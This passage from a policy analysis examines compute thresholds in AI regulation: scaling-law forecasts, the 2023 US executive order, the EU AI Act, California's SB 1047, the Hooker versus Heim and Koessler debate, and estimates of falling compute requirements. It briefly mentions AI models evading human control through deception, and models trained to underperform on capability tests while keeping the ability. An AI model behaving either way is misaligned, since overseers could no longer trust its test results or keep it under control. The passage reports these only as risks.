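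Small models need careful tuning because few settings suit them. Only 7.9 percent of randomly chosen combinations of settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss at 4 million parameters, compared with 28.1 percent at 134 million. Gadre and colleagues tuned their small models at 20 tokens per parameter and reused those settings at the other ratios, so poor tuning may explain some of the scatter in their scores, though nobody has shown that it does. Long-range forecasts are difficult even with good tuning. Lourie and colleagues warn that extrapolating the loss from such small models compounds small errors, and they recommend using small experiments mainly to compare designs.

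### Forecasts across model families

The forecasts above apply to one developer's models. A regulator using compute as a guide has to compare models from many developers, and forecasts across developers are less accurate. In *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws*, Montgomery, Park and colleagues (2025) fitted scores to training compute and the length of the text a model is given, using 12 versions of two Llama 2 models, and then predicted three kinds of scores for five other models. The average error was 1.9 points out of 100 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, which had about five times the compute of the largest model in the fit, and 6.8 points for four models from Google and Alibaba. The largest error was for Gemma-2-2B, which had used the least compute of the five and scored 26 points higher than predicted on common-sense reasoning.

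Those four models are a small sample, but Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) had found the same kind of difference on a larger scale in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They used 77 public models from 21 families (sets of models of different sizes from one developer) rather than training their own. They collected the models' scores on eight standard tests and looked for a few underlying quantities that would explain most of the variation.

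A single quantity, roughly a weighted average of all the scores, accounted for nearly 80 percent of the variation, and three quantities for about 97 percent. The other two mainly reflected skill at reasoning and at programming. Within each family, the main quantity rose in a nearly straight line with the logarithm of training compute. For a model in family f with training compute C, they write

S ≈ θ_f · log C + ν_f,

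where S stands for the underlying capabilities. The constants θ and ν differ between families because some developers get more capability out of the same compute. The conversion from S to a score on a harder task is an S-shaped curve that all families share. If this is right, compute ranks models well within a family, but comparing two families requires knowing how efficient each one is.

The shared curve includes models from every family, so it has many more points than any one developer could provide. Ruan and colleagues report that the curve let them predict several supposedly emergent abilities from models weaker than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. They also used models weaker than GPT-3.5 to predict GPT-4's scores as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many steps. They published their fitted curves in advance and committed to checking them against later models.

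Ruan and colleagues predicted GPT-4's results on harder tests from its scores on simpler ones, not from its training compute, which OpenAI has not published. Those scores exist only once the model does, so a developer can use the method to estimate how a finished model will do on a harder test. To use it before training, the developer also needs the line relating compute to simpler-test scores for its own model family, which is available only if it has already trained smaller models in the same way.

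In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated how high scores go among models built with a given amount of pre-training compute, which is closer to a regulator's question. They used about 5,000 models from public leaderboards and evaluated some 2,000 more, most of which had gone through post-training. For each of six tests, they fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 percent of models at any level of compute should fall below. At 10^24 FLOP, this boundary is 83 percent on IFEval, a test of following instructions, 54 percent on difficult competition mathematics, and 42 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

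Compute predicted this upper boundary better than it predicted the score of a particular base model. Models that had only been pre-trained often scored lower than others trained with less compute, while the boundary after post-training rose steadily. Base models scored slightly below the boundary on tests of knowledge but far below it in mathematics and instruction-following.

Zhang and colleagues checked whether a boundary fitted to models from one period would hold for models released in the following three months. On four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 percent. That gap measures the share of models, not the error in predicted scores. A boundary drawn much too high would also pass, because at most 100 percent of models can fall below it, which is one reason they report a second measure of fit. They also tested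 only amounts of compute that the earlier models had covered. Averaged over all six tests, the share was off by 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a flat line that ignored compute, so accounting for compute helped, but not by a lot.

On the difficult mathematics problems, later models kept scoring above the earlier boundary for the same pre-training compute. A mathematics ceiling estimated for one year's models can therefore be too low for the next year's, even when the ceiling for knowledge tests remains accurate.

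### When an ability will appear

A policymaker may care less about a model's score than about how much compute a particular level of ability requires, or when a developer will reach it. The errors above are all in scores, losses or coverage, and none of these studies reports how far off its forecasts would be in compute or time. A rough conversion is possible, but it depends on how quickly the score rises.

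In the earlier invented example, a tenfold increase in compute raises the score by about 17 points, from 31 to 48 percent. An error of 5.6 points, like the one on GSM8K, corresponds to a factor of about 2 in compute. If training compute grows fourfold a year, that is a little over six months of growth. At the bottom of the same curve, where a tenfold increase raises the score by only 4.5 points, the same error corresponds to more than a factor of ten in compute, or over a year and a half of growth.

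The forecast would be much more precise if forecasters already knew the loss at which the ability appears. Suppose it appears at 2.2 nats, the irreducible loss is 1.82, and the reducible loss falls as C^(−0.18), where C is training compute. An error of 0.7 percent in the predicted loss would then change the estimate of compute needed by only about 25 percent. But Du and colleagues had to train models past their threshold of 2.2 to find it.

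The more accurate forecasts all avoided this problem by leaving out cases in which small models showed no ability. OpenAI dropped the hardest programming problems, Gadre and colleagues kept 17 of 46 tests, and Krajewski and colleagues excluded runs that scored close to chance. Krajewski and colleagues say that extrapolation is reliable only above an amount of compute that varies by task, and they recommend that forecasters state that amount. A developer whose small models have never succeeded at a task can still use a more sensitive measure, run many more attempts, or look at other developers' models that have begun to succeed. If none of these shows progress, the developer can't use a smooth loss curve to predict when the ability will appear.

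## Compute thresholds enter law, and the argument over them (2023–2024)

Most of this evidence on forecasting appeared after lawmakers had chosen their thresholds. The first compute threshold to take effect was in Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order (Federal Register, 2023) defined a "dual-use foundation model" mainly by what it can do. The model had to be trained on broad data, have at least tens of billions of parameters, and perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against these uses.

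Nobody can check whether a model meets this definition until the model exists. The order therefore required the Secretary of Commerce to set technical conditions and update them regularly, and it supplied temporary ones. Under these, developers had to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the data was primarily biological sequences. Owners also had to report computing clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second, which at top speed would pass 10^26 operations in about 12 days.

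A developer above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training runs, how it protected those runs and the finished parameters from theft, and the results of any red-teaming, a structured search for a model's flaws and dangerous abilities. The order did not require red-teaming, though Heim and Koessler think the duty to report results put strong pressure on developers to do it. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

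### The European line

The European Parliament and Council adopted the EU AI Act in June 2024. The Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Heim and Koessler explain that a model falls into this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and that the law presumes this if training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the 2023 US executive order. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and attack.

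A developer can contest this presumption by arguing that its model, though above the threshold, poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold on other grounds, such as the quality of its training data or its number of users. The Act counts compute more broadly than Heim and Koessler recommend, because its recitals include compute used for fine-tuning and for generating synthetic training data.

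Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. Meta's largest Llama 3 model, at 3.8 × 10^25, also fell between the two. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model officially reported to exceed 10^25 FLOP, Inflection-2, and none officially reported to exceed 10^26. They knew of several others estimated to exceed 10^25, including GPT-4 and Google's Gemini Ultra.

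The sections of the American order that set the thresholds don't explain why they were chosen. Heim and Koessler infer from the thresholds' levels that the United States wanted to cover models more advanced than any yet built, while the EU also wanted to cover the most advanced existing ones. The European definition supports this reading, since it compares a model with the most advanced models of its time. But the inference explains only roughly why each threshold lies where it does, and it doesn't show that danger begins there.

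The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker (2024) wrote in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that no policy with a compute threshold had justified its number. She cited the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian's view that the American figures had huge "signaling power", and thought they probably shaped the European debate. That influence might explain why the EU used compute at all, but not why it chose a threshold ten times lower than the American one.

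### California's SB 1047

California's legislators discussed the compute threshold more openly. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. The text in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of computing. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing $500 million of damage. The bill would have prohibited release if the risk of such harm was unreasonable, and would have required yearly outside audits from 2026.

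The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, in *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), described the bill's 10^26 threshold as roughly ten times the compute of any existing model. It answered "Possible, but unlikely" to the question of whether GPT-4 could cause critical harm. That answer supports leaving GPT-4 out, but it doesn't favour 10^26 over, say, 5 × 10^25 or 10^27. By Epoch's estimate, GPT-4 was only a factor of five below the threshold, a smaller margin than the committee thought.

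The committee expected the compute threshold to become outdated and saw reasons to either lower or raise it. Better data and designs might make a model trained with 10^25 operations capable of critical harm. Models trained with 10^26 might instead prove harmless, and testing them all would then waste regulators' time once models a thousand times larger existed. The committee's amendments let a state body change the compute threshold from 2027, but only the legislature could change the $100 million figure.

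SB 1047's $100 million cost condition could have mattered more than its compute figure. Heim and Koessler estimate that 10^26 operations cost about $70 million if an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they consider optimistic. At that price, the bill would not have covered a model trained with just over 10^26 operations. Those operations would have cost $100 million at about $2.57 an hour. As chips became cheaper, $100 million would have bought more operations, so the effective compute threshold would have risen without anyone deciding to raise it.

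Fine-tuning was another difficulty, because a tiny amount of extra compute could undo a developer's safety work. Under the bill, responsibility for a fine-tuned version of a covered model passed from the original developer to whoever fine-tuned it only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. But the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, which it put at roughly 200,000 tokens. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was pre-trained on 13 trillion tokens, or 65 million times as many.

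California's Assembly passed SB 1047 by 49 votes to 15 (JURIST, *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth*, 2024), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill would apply strict standards to a large model even when it did basic tasks, without considering whether a system handled sensitive data or made critical decisions.

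Newsom's two objections have different remedies. If small models can be dangerous, a law could add another way to cover them, as the EU did. If danger depends on use, lawmakers need separate rules for uses such as hiring or medicine, which no model threshold can replace. Heim and Koessler agree on the second point and say that most requirements in a full system of AI regulation should not depend on compute. Neither objection implies that the largest models are safe enough to leave unregulated. Newsom didn't claim that they were, and he wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

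### The case for a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend compute thresholds mainly by comparing them with the alternatives. A regulator who wants to act before a model is trained needs a measure available by then. Large runs take tens of thousands of chips and cost millions of dollars, so developers already estimate the compute in advance. If the estimate is above a threshold, the developer can tighten security against theft before the model exists.

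Outsiders can also check total compute, because a cloud company knows how much hardware a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's code or training data. A developer can evade a threshold by using less compute, but the model will usually be weaker unless the training method also improves. Capability tests are easier to game, because a developer can deliberately train a model to do badly on a particular test while keeping the ability the test is meant to measure. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies.

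Capability tests are closer to what regulators care about, but they can't be run until a model exists, and small changes in the wording of a question can change the result. A failed test also doesn't prove that an ability is absent, because a better prompt or more fine-tuning might bring it out. Counting users helps show how many people a failure would affect, but a developer only knows the number after release. Direct estimates of risk would be ideal, but there is little historical data to base them on.

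Heim and Koessler therefore suggest that the less accurately a measure tracks risk, the less a rule based on it should demand. Compute is easy to measure but only loosely related to risk, so crossing a threshold should trigger notification, testing and a risk assessment. The safeguards required of the developer should then depend on the results. Other regulators already use thresholds this way. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant exceeds a certain concentration, and investigates further only if it does. The EU requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users to assess the risks they pose, without presuming that every such platform is harmful.

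*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* reaches much the same conclusion. It also suggests that a court deciding whether a developer should have foreseen some harm could treat the model's training compute as evidence, even where no law sets a threshold. This would avoid the need for a single cutoff, but developers would know less in advance about what the law required.

### Hooker's objections

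Hooker argues that the relation between compute and risk is too uncertain, and changes too fast, for a fixed threshold to be useful. She points to small models that beat much larger ones, such as Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, which easily outperforms Falcon with 180 billion. On the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of freely available models, the best daily scores for models of at most 13 billion parameters rose from an average of about 39 percent to about 77 percent in roughly two years.

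These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute thresholds than they seem, because they are based on parameter counts rather than training operations. A small model trained on enough text can take more compute than a much larger one, as the earlier comparison with Chinchilla showed. Hooker also compares the best small models with all the large ones. If hundreds of teams submit small models, the best of those models will beat some badly made large ones even if compute is a good predictor overall.

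Her broader argument, which doesn't depend on the leaderboard, is that a model can be improved with little extra training compute by cleaning its data, fine-tuning it, training it on a stronger model's outputs, or letting it search for information or spend longer on an answer. She adds that compute totals don't reflect safety work. If two developers use the same amount of compute but only one trains its model to refuse dangerous requests, both models fall on the same side of a threshold.

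Hooker also thinks the laws left too much room for manipulation. They did not specify whether to count one model's compute or the total when a developer trains several models separately and combines them only in use. The biological threshold applied only to models trained "primarily" on biological sequences, so a developer could avoid it by keeping such data below half of the total. At least one model, xTrimoPGLM, had already exceeded that threshold by a factor of six without clear signs of greater danger. Heim and Koessler were themselves unsure whether a biological threshold made sense, because data quality matters more for specialised biological tools and because these tools need only about a hundredth as much compute as general models, so many more developers can build them.

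Hooker makes a strong case that no one can say how much compute makes a model dangerous. Choosing a threshold scientifically would require forecasting when a particular dangerous ability will appear, and such forecasts are poor when small models show no sign of the ability. She also objects that the American threshold covered no model then in use, so it did nothing about existing harms such as disinformation and bias. That is a fair point about priorities, but a rule meant to give warning of new dangers has to cover future models.

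### Moving thresholds and a risk index

Hooker compares compute thresholds with the birth weight below which doctors give a baby extra care. A fixed number works there because the distribution of birth weights hardly changes from year to year. The distribution of training compute is highly skewed and changes quickly, so she recommends a threshold that adjusts automatically, like the EU's poverty line, which is set at 60 percent of median income.

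Under her proposal, regulators would examine the top 5 to 10 percent of each year's models, ranked by an index that combined compute with other measures, such as general performance and tests for the particular risks that worry the government. They could rank specialised models separately, so that a biology model was compared only with similar ones. This would give regulators a steady supply of models to examine, which would help them build expertise.

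An index could catch a small model that is unusually good at something dangerous, which a compute threshold would miss. But a percentile depends on how many models count towards it. If 200 models came out one year and 400 the next, the top 5 percent would grow from 10 to 20, even if all the additional models were small and harmless. Developers also couldn't know whether a planned model would fall in the top 5 percent, since the test results would come only after training and the ranking would depend on what others released.

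Heim and Koessler mention a simpler moving threshold, set at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest existing model. If GPT-4 had been the largest, with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, this threshold would have started at 2 × 10^24. If the largest model's compute grew fourfold a year, the threshold would reach about 1.3 × 10^26 three years later, and a model trained with five times GPT-4's compute would be exempt. Such a threshold keeps attention on the leading models but does not track a fixed level of danger, especially if better methods are lowering the compute that a dangerous ability requires.

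Heim and Koessler respond to Hooker briefly. They accept that she raises relevant problems, and cite her when they call compute a very crude proxy, but say that she neglects the purpose of compute thresholds and misrepresents the laws that contain them. Both laws provided for updates, and both used the threshold mainly to trigger reporting and closer examination. On manipulation, they reply that the details of counting compute are not critical when it is growing fourfold a year. A twofold difference in the count equals only about six months of growth, but it could still determine whether a model near the threshold exceeds it.

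Much of the dispute is therefore about what a threshold is meant to mark. Hooker is right that nobody has shown that models become dangerous at 10^25 FLOP. A threshold used only to decide when a regulator should start asking questions needs much less evidence, but compute still has to predict risk better than chance.

### Does the chain hold?

Heim and Koessler argue that training compute tracks risk because compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk. But even if each of these correlations holds, compute may not correlate with risk.

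Suppose that a model's compute and the amount of virology in its training text vary independently, that its score on a biology test depends equally on both, and that the risk it poses depends only on the virology. With each quantity scaled to have a variance of 1,

capability = (compute + virology) / √2.

Compute then has a correlation of 0.71 with capability, and capability has a correlation of 0.71 with risk, but compute has no correlation with risk at all. In general, if two successive correlations are a and b, the correlation between the two ends can be anywhere in the range

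ab ± √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)).

If two links each have a correlation of 0.7, the correlation between the two ends can be anywhere from −0.02 to 1. If each link has a correlation of 0.9, the range is 0.62 to 1, so links this strong guarantee a positive correlation.

Multiplying the correlations, as in the earlier example with 0.8 at each link, requires that each quantity affect only the next one, in a straight-line relation, with independent errors. Under those conditions, three links of 0.9 give a correlation of 0.9³, or 0.73, between compute and risk, so compute accounts for about half of the variation in risk. Without them, the correlation could be as low as 0.22.

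The assumption that compute is linked to risk only through capability is doubtful. A developer that can afford a lot of compute can also afford to attract more users, which raises the harm a failure could do, and to pay for more safety work, which lowers the risk. Nobody knows which effect is larger.

Even with a correlation of 0.73, compute would be a weak predictor of risk among models near a threshold. Suppose the correlation holds across all models, and their compute has a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, or a factor of 100. Among leading models, if the standard deviation is only a factor of two, the same relation would give a correlation of about 0.16. The chain makes it plausible that compute predicts risk, but showing that it does requires testing models for dangerous abilities and comparing the results with their compute.

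### Missed models and wrongly caught ones

How good the proxy must be depends on the cost of its mistakes. An invented example shows how much that cost differs between a filter, which selects models for testing, and a rule that imposes safeguards directly. Suppose that 20 models are above 10^25 FLOP and 2 of them are dangerous. Four of the 20 are also above 10^26, and 1 of those 4 is dangerous. A third dangerous model is below both thresholds. Testing a model costs $1 million, safeguards that make it safe cost $100 million, and each dangerous model left without safeguards causes $500 million of harm. Under the filter, only models that test as dangerous need safeguards.

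| Rule | Harmless models caught | Dangerous models missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 3 | $1,500 million |
| Tests above 10^25 | 18 | 1 | $720 million |
| Tests above 10^26 | 3 | 2 | $1,104 million |
| Safeguards above 10^25 | 18 | 1 | $2,500 million |
| Safeguards above 10^26 | 3 | 2 | $1,400 million |

The lower threshold is better as a filter for deciding which models to test, because testing 18 harmless models costs only $18 million. If crossing the threshold means mandatory safeguards, applying them to those 18 models costs $1.8 billion, which makes the lower threshold worse than no rule and the higher one only slightly better than no rule. This supports Heim and Koessler's view that, other things being equal, stricter requirements should come with higher thresholds.

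The result also assumes that the tests work. If they found only one of the two dangerous models above 10^25, the total cost of the filter would rise to $1.12 billion, still less than the cost of either safeguards rule. But if each missed model caused $10 billion of harm, the filter with the same tests would cost about $20 billion, compared with $12 billion for safeguards on every model above 10^25. So there is a case for requiring safeguards on the basis of compute alone when the possible harm is very large and tests are unreliable. Heim and Koessler partly allow for this by accepting a few precautions triggered by compute, such as stronger security against theft, provided that developers can drop them if later tests show they are unnecessary.

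The American order's threshold was ten times higher than the European law's. By the same reasoning, it should have been lower, because the order mainly required reports, while the European law also requires developers to reduce risks.

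## The compute needed for a given capability falls (from 2024)

The American and European thresholds were fixed numbers of operations. The faster algorithms improve, the sooner a fixed number stops corresponding to the same level of capability. Researchers measure this progress as the fall in compute needed for a given result. In an early study of image recognition, Hernandez and Brown rebuilt classifiers from different years and trained each until it matched AlexNet, the leading model of 2012. By 2019 this took 44 times less compute, which means the compute needed had halved about every 15 months.

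### Adding time to a scaling law

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated the rate for language models without retraining old ones. They collected published results for about 200 models from 2012 to 2023, tested on Wikipedia articles or a standard collection called Penn Treebank, and added the publication year Y to the Chinchilla formula:

L = E + (A/N^α) · e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B/D^β) · e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

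Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are the rates at which better methods shrink the size and data terms. A later model with the same N parameters and D tokens has a lower loss, as if it had more of both. Its effective compute is the product of these larger, "effective" numbers of parameters and tokens. For instance, if effective parameters and effective data each doubled every 16.8 months, effective compute would double every 8.4 months.

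Ho and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halves about every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This means it falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year (1.8 to 6.3), which people usually round to 3. If the trend is extended from 2014 to 2023, better methods were worth a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Actual compute grew about a millionfold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billionfold.

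No pair of models in the data shows a saving anywhere near 22,000, and the rate itself is hard to estimate. Methods and compute improved together, so it is hard to tell which one lowered the loss. The formula also counts better training text as algorithmic progress, because it can't separate better text from better use of the same text. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho concedes that the formula assumes all developers have equally good methods at any one time, a weakness Parker Whitfill had pointed out. Without that assumption, the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower.

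### From loss to test scores

Loss on Wikipedia doesn't reflect most of what developers do in post-training. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, therefore used test scores. A single test covers too narrow a range of ability to follow progress for years, so they combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. They gave each model a capability and each test a difficulty, on one scale, and assumed that a model's score depends on the gap between the two through an S-shaped curve. They then related a model's capability S to its training compute F:

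S = k · ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability increases with extra compute, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

To separate k from b, they needed models that differed in compute but shared a training recipe. They had enough data for three such families, Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

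This result depends heavily on k. The leading models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year. If their compute grew fourfold a year, that growth accounts for 0.168 × ln 4, or 0.23 units, and better methods have to account for the rest. In the Llama 3.1 family, k was only 0.12, so compute accounts for less of the gain and the estimated contribution of better methods rises to 20× a year. The Llama 2 family gives 4×. Allowing for statistical error, the range is 1 to 50×. The researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 differs from the others. The gap between their 6× and the earlier 3× is well within the uncertainty of both estimates.

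### Catching up with a leader

A regulator may care more about how soon others can match the leading models with less compute than about progress among the leading models themselves. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, measured the speed of this catch-up directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each of several scores on an index of ten tests, its Technical Governance Team identified the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute over time. The compute needed fell by a factor of 16 a year on the median line, and by a factor of about 60 a year on an average of the lines weighted by judgement.

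The individual lines are very noisy, with rates from 2× to about 30,000× a year. The steepest starts with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level with roughly a tenth of the estimated compute. Methods had not improved tenfold in that week; xAI had used far more compute than the best available methods required. When MIRI left out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, however, the average rate fell only to 44× a year and the median stayed at 16×.

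As a check, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out 7.5 months after Qwen2.5-72B, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on tests, which implies that the training compute needed falls about 40× a year. But the newer model writes out long reasoning before it answers, so using it takes more compute, which offsets part of the saving in training. For the following year, the author expected a fall of 20×, with an 80 percent interval from 2× to 200×. One critic in the comments considered the method unreliable but forecast a 13-fold fall over that year in the compute needed to reach one score level.

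| Estimate | Years covered | Result held fixed | Annual fall in compute | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 2012–2023 | Loss on text | about 3× | 1.8–6.3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Mainly 2023–2025 | Capability from 38 tests | about 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | 2023–2025 | Score on an index of 10 tests | 16–60× | 2–200× |

Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know a result is possible and can copy methods or learn from the leader's model. The MIRI estimate also includes post-training, which the 2024 estimate leaves out. But some of the difference is probably an artifact, because the index includes tasks, such as using software tools, on which developers had done little training two years earlier, and newer models are more likely to have been tuned to the tests. Anson Ho guesses in the Epoch AI newsletter that the rate for all training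 is 10× a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 50×.

The rate also seems to differ between abilities. The ceiling that Zhang and colleagues fitted for difficult mathematics kept rising, while the ceilings for four other tests hardly moved from one quarter to the next. At 60× a year, a quarter's progress would be equivalent to 2.8 times as much compute, which should have been visible on those four tests, whereas at 3× a year it would be equivalent to only 1.3 times as much and easy to miss.

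### Three years under a fixed threshold

Suppose reaching some capability takes 10^25 FLOP today. If the requirement falls by a factor of r each year, it will be 10^25 / r^t after t years. The last column of the table gives the cost of that much compute, using Heim and Koessler's estimate of about $70 million for 10^26 operations and ignoring any change in chip prices.

| Annual fall | After one year | After three years | Chip rental after three years |
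|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3.7 × 10^23 | $260,000 |
| 6× | 1.7 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^22 | $32,000 |
| 16× | 6.3 × 10^23 | 2.4 × 10^21 | $1,700 |
| 60× | 1.7 × 10^23 | 4.6 × 10^19 | $32 |

The last row is not believable, because it implies that a single A100 chip could train a model as good as GPT-4 in less than two days. A catch-up rate measured over a year or two can't be extended like this, since it includes one-off savings such as replacing an inefficient model with an efficient one. But even at the slowest rate in the table, a capability that once took the threshold amount of compute takes 27 times less after three years, which is a serious problem for a fixed threshold.

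If a regulator kept lowering the threshold to match the falling compute needed for a given capability, it would eventually have to examine a very large number of models, most of them from developers with little money. A threshold of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP would cover Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, a small model that people can run on their own computers.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt that progress is a single multiplier that applies equally to everyone, as the calculations above assume. They tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain by changing one part of a small language model at a time and measuring how much compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The changes together reduced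 it by a factor of 7.9, although multiplying their separate effects predicts 21.7. Even with other inventions that the researchers knew only from published work, the total gain at small scale was below 100×.

They found that most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, the recurrent networks standard before 2017, with transformers. They trained both at several sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and the transformers' loss fell more steeply with compute. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a reducible loss of 3.4 nats, and 29 times less to reach 2.5 nats. Hestness and colleagues had found no design change that steepened the slope, but they had compared only older kinds of network.

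A difference in slope makes the saving itself grow with compute. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−x) for LSTMs and as C^(−y) for transformers, where y is larger than x. An LSTM then needs compute proportional to C^(y/x) to match a transformer trained with C, so the saving grows as

C^(y/x − 1).

If x were 0.10 and y were 0.15, for example, the saving would grow as the square root of compute. With compute growing fourfold a year, the saving would double every year, even if researchers had invented no new algorithms since the transformer.

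Gundlach and colleagues extend their curves to the compute used in 2023 and account for a gain of 3,360× over an LSTM. The switch to transformers contributes 352× and the Chinchilla rule 3.7×, together 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. This is a very long extrapolation from tiny networks, and it leaves out better data and post-training. Epoch AI's newsletter points out that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by gains that depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as settled that a single multiplier is the wrong model. It describes an extreme alternative in which better algorithms help only developers with enough compute to use them. The experiments so far don't establish anything that strong.

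If even part of the gain depends on scale, effective compute is a poor unit for a law to use. The same transformer's effective compute is 8 or 29 times its actual compute, depending on the loss chosen for the comparison, and it may show no gain when measured against another transformer. Legislators would have to specify a reference model and a scale. A small group also couldn't assume it would get the compute savings measured among leading models, so models that reach a given capability with little compute might arrive later than the table suggests.

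### Better models with less compute

Some efficient models are already below the legal thresholds. Falcon 180B, which the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, using 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, released seven months later, took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a fifth as much, but Hooker cites it as easily the better model.

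Llama probably came out ahead because of better training text and post-training, not because Meta split its compute better between model size and data. Falcon had 19 tokens per parameter, almost exactly the Chinchilla ratio, while Meta's model was heavily over-trained. The corrected Chinchilla formula, which assumes the same text and methods for both, predicts a lower loss for a model with Falcon's size and data (1.93 nats) than for one with Llama's (2.02). A fivefold saving in seven months would be about 17× a year, but the two models came from different developers, so the comparison partly measures how far Falcon lagged behind the best practice of its time.

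DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, is a better test because its predecessor in the comparison, GPT-4, was the leading model of its day. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. It was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

If every parameter had been active, the total would have been about 6 × 10^25.

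On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests by the Rosetta Stone method, DeepSeek-V3 scores 133 and the original GPT-4 scores 126. GPT-4 came out 21 months earlier and took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train, more than six times as much as DeepSeek-V3. If the scores are right, the compute needed to reach GPT-4's level fell by a factor of at least 2.9 a year, though their margins of error overlap. Unlike GPT-4's, DeepSeek-V3's training compute is well below the European threshold.

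### Learning from a larger model

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the outputs of a larger "teacher". The student can learn from text the teacher has written and, if the developer has access to them, from the teacher's probabilities. The probabilities contain more information than the text alone because they give the likelihood of every possible continuation of a phrase such as "she was born in", rather than the single continuation found in an ordinary document.

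Distillation can greatly reduce the compute needed to train a model. According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the early student model DistilBERT kept 97 percent of the performance of its teacher, BERT, with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. But BERT had to be trained first, so the two models together took about 103 percent of BERT's compute. The saving goes to developers who train another student from an existing teacher, or who use a teacher that a rival trained.

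The teacher also uses compute to generate the training data. If the largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, generated a trillion tokens at 2N operations each, it would use 8.1 × 10^23 FLOP. That is more than the training compute of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, and the 6ND estimate of the student's training compute would not include any of it.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier propose counting the teacher's training compute, which would fix this omission but would also put every student of a 10^25 FLOP teacher above the European threshold, however weak the student was. A developer who paid to use another company's model as a teacher might not know how much compute was used to train it.

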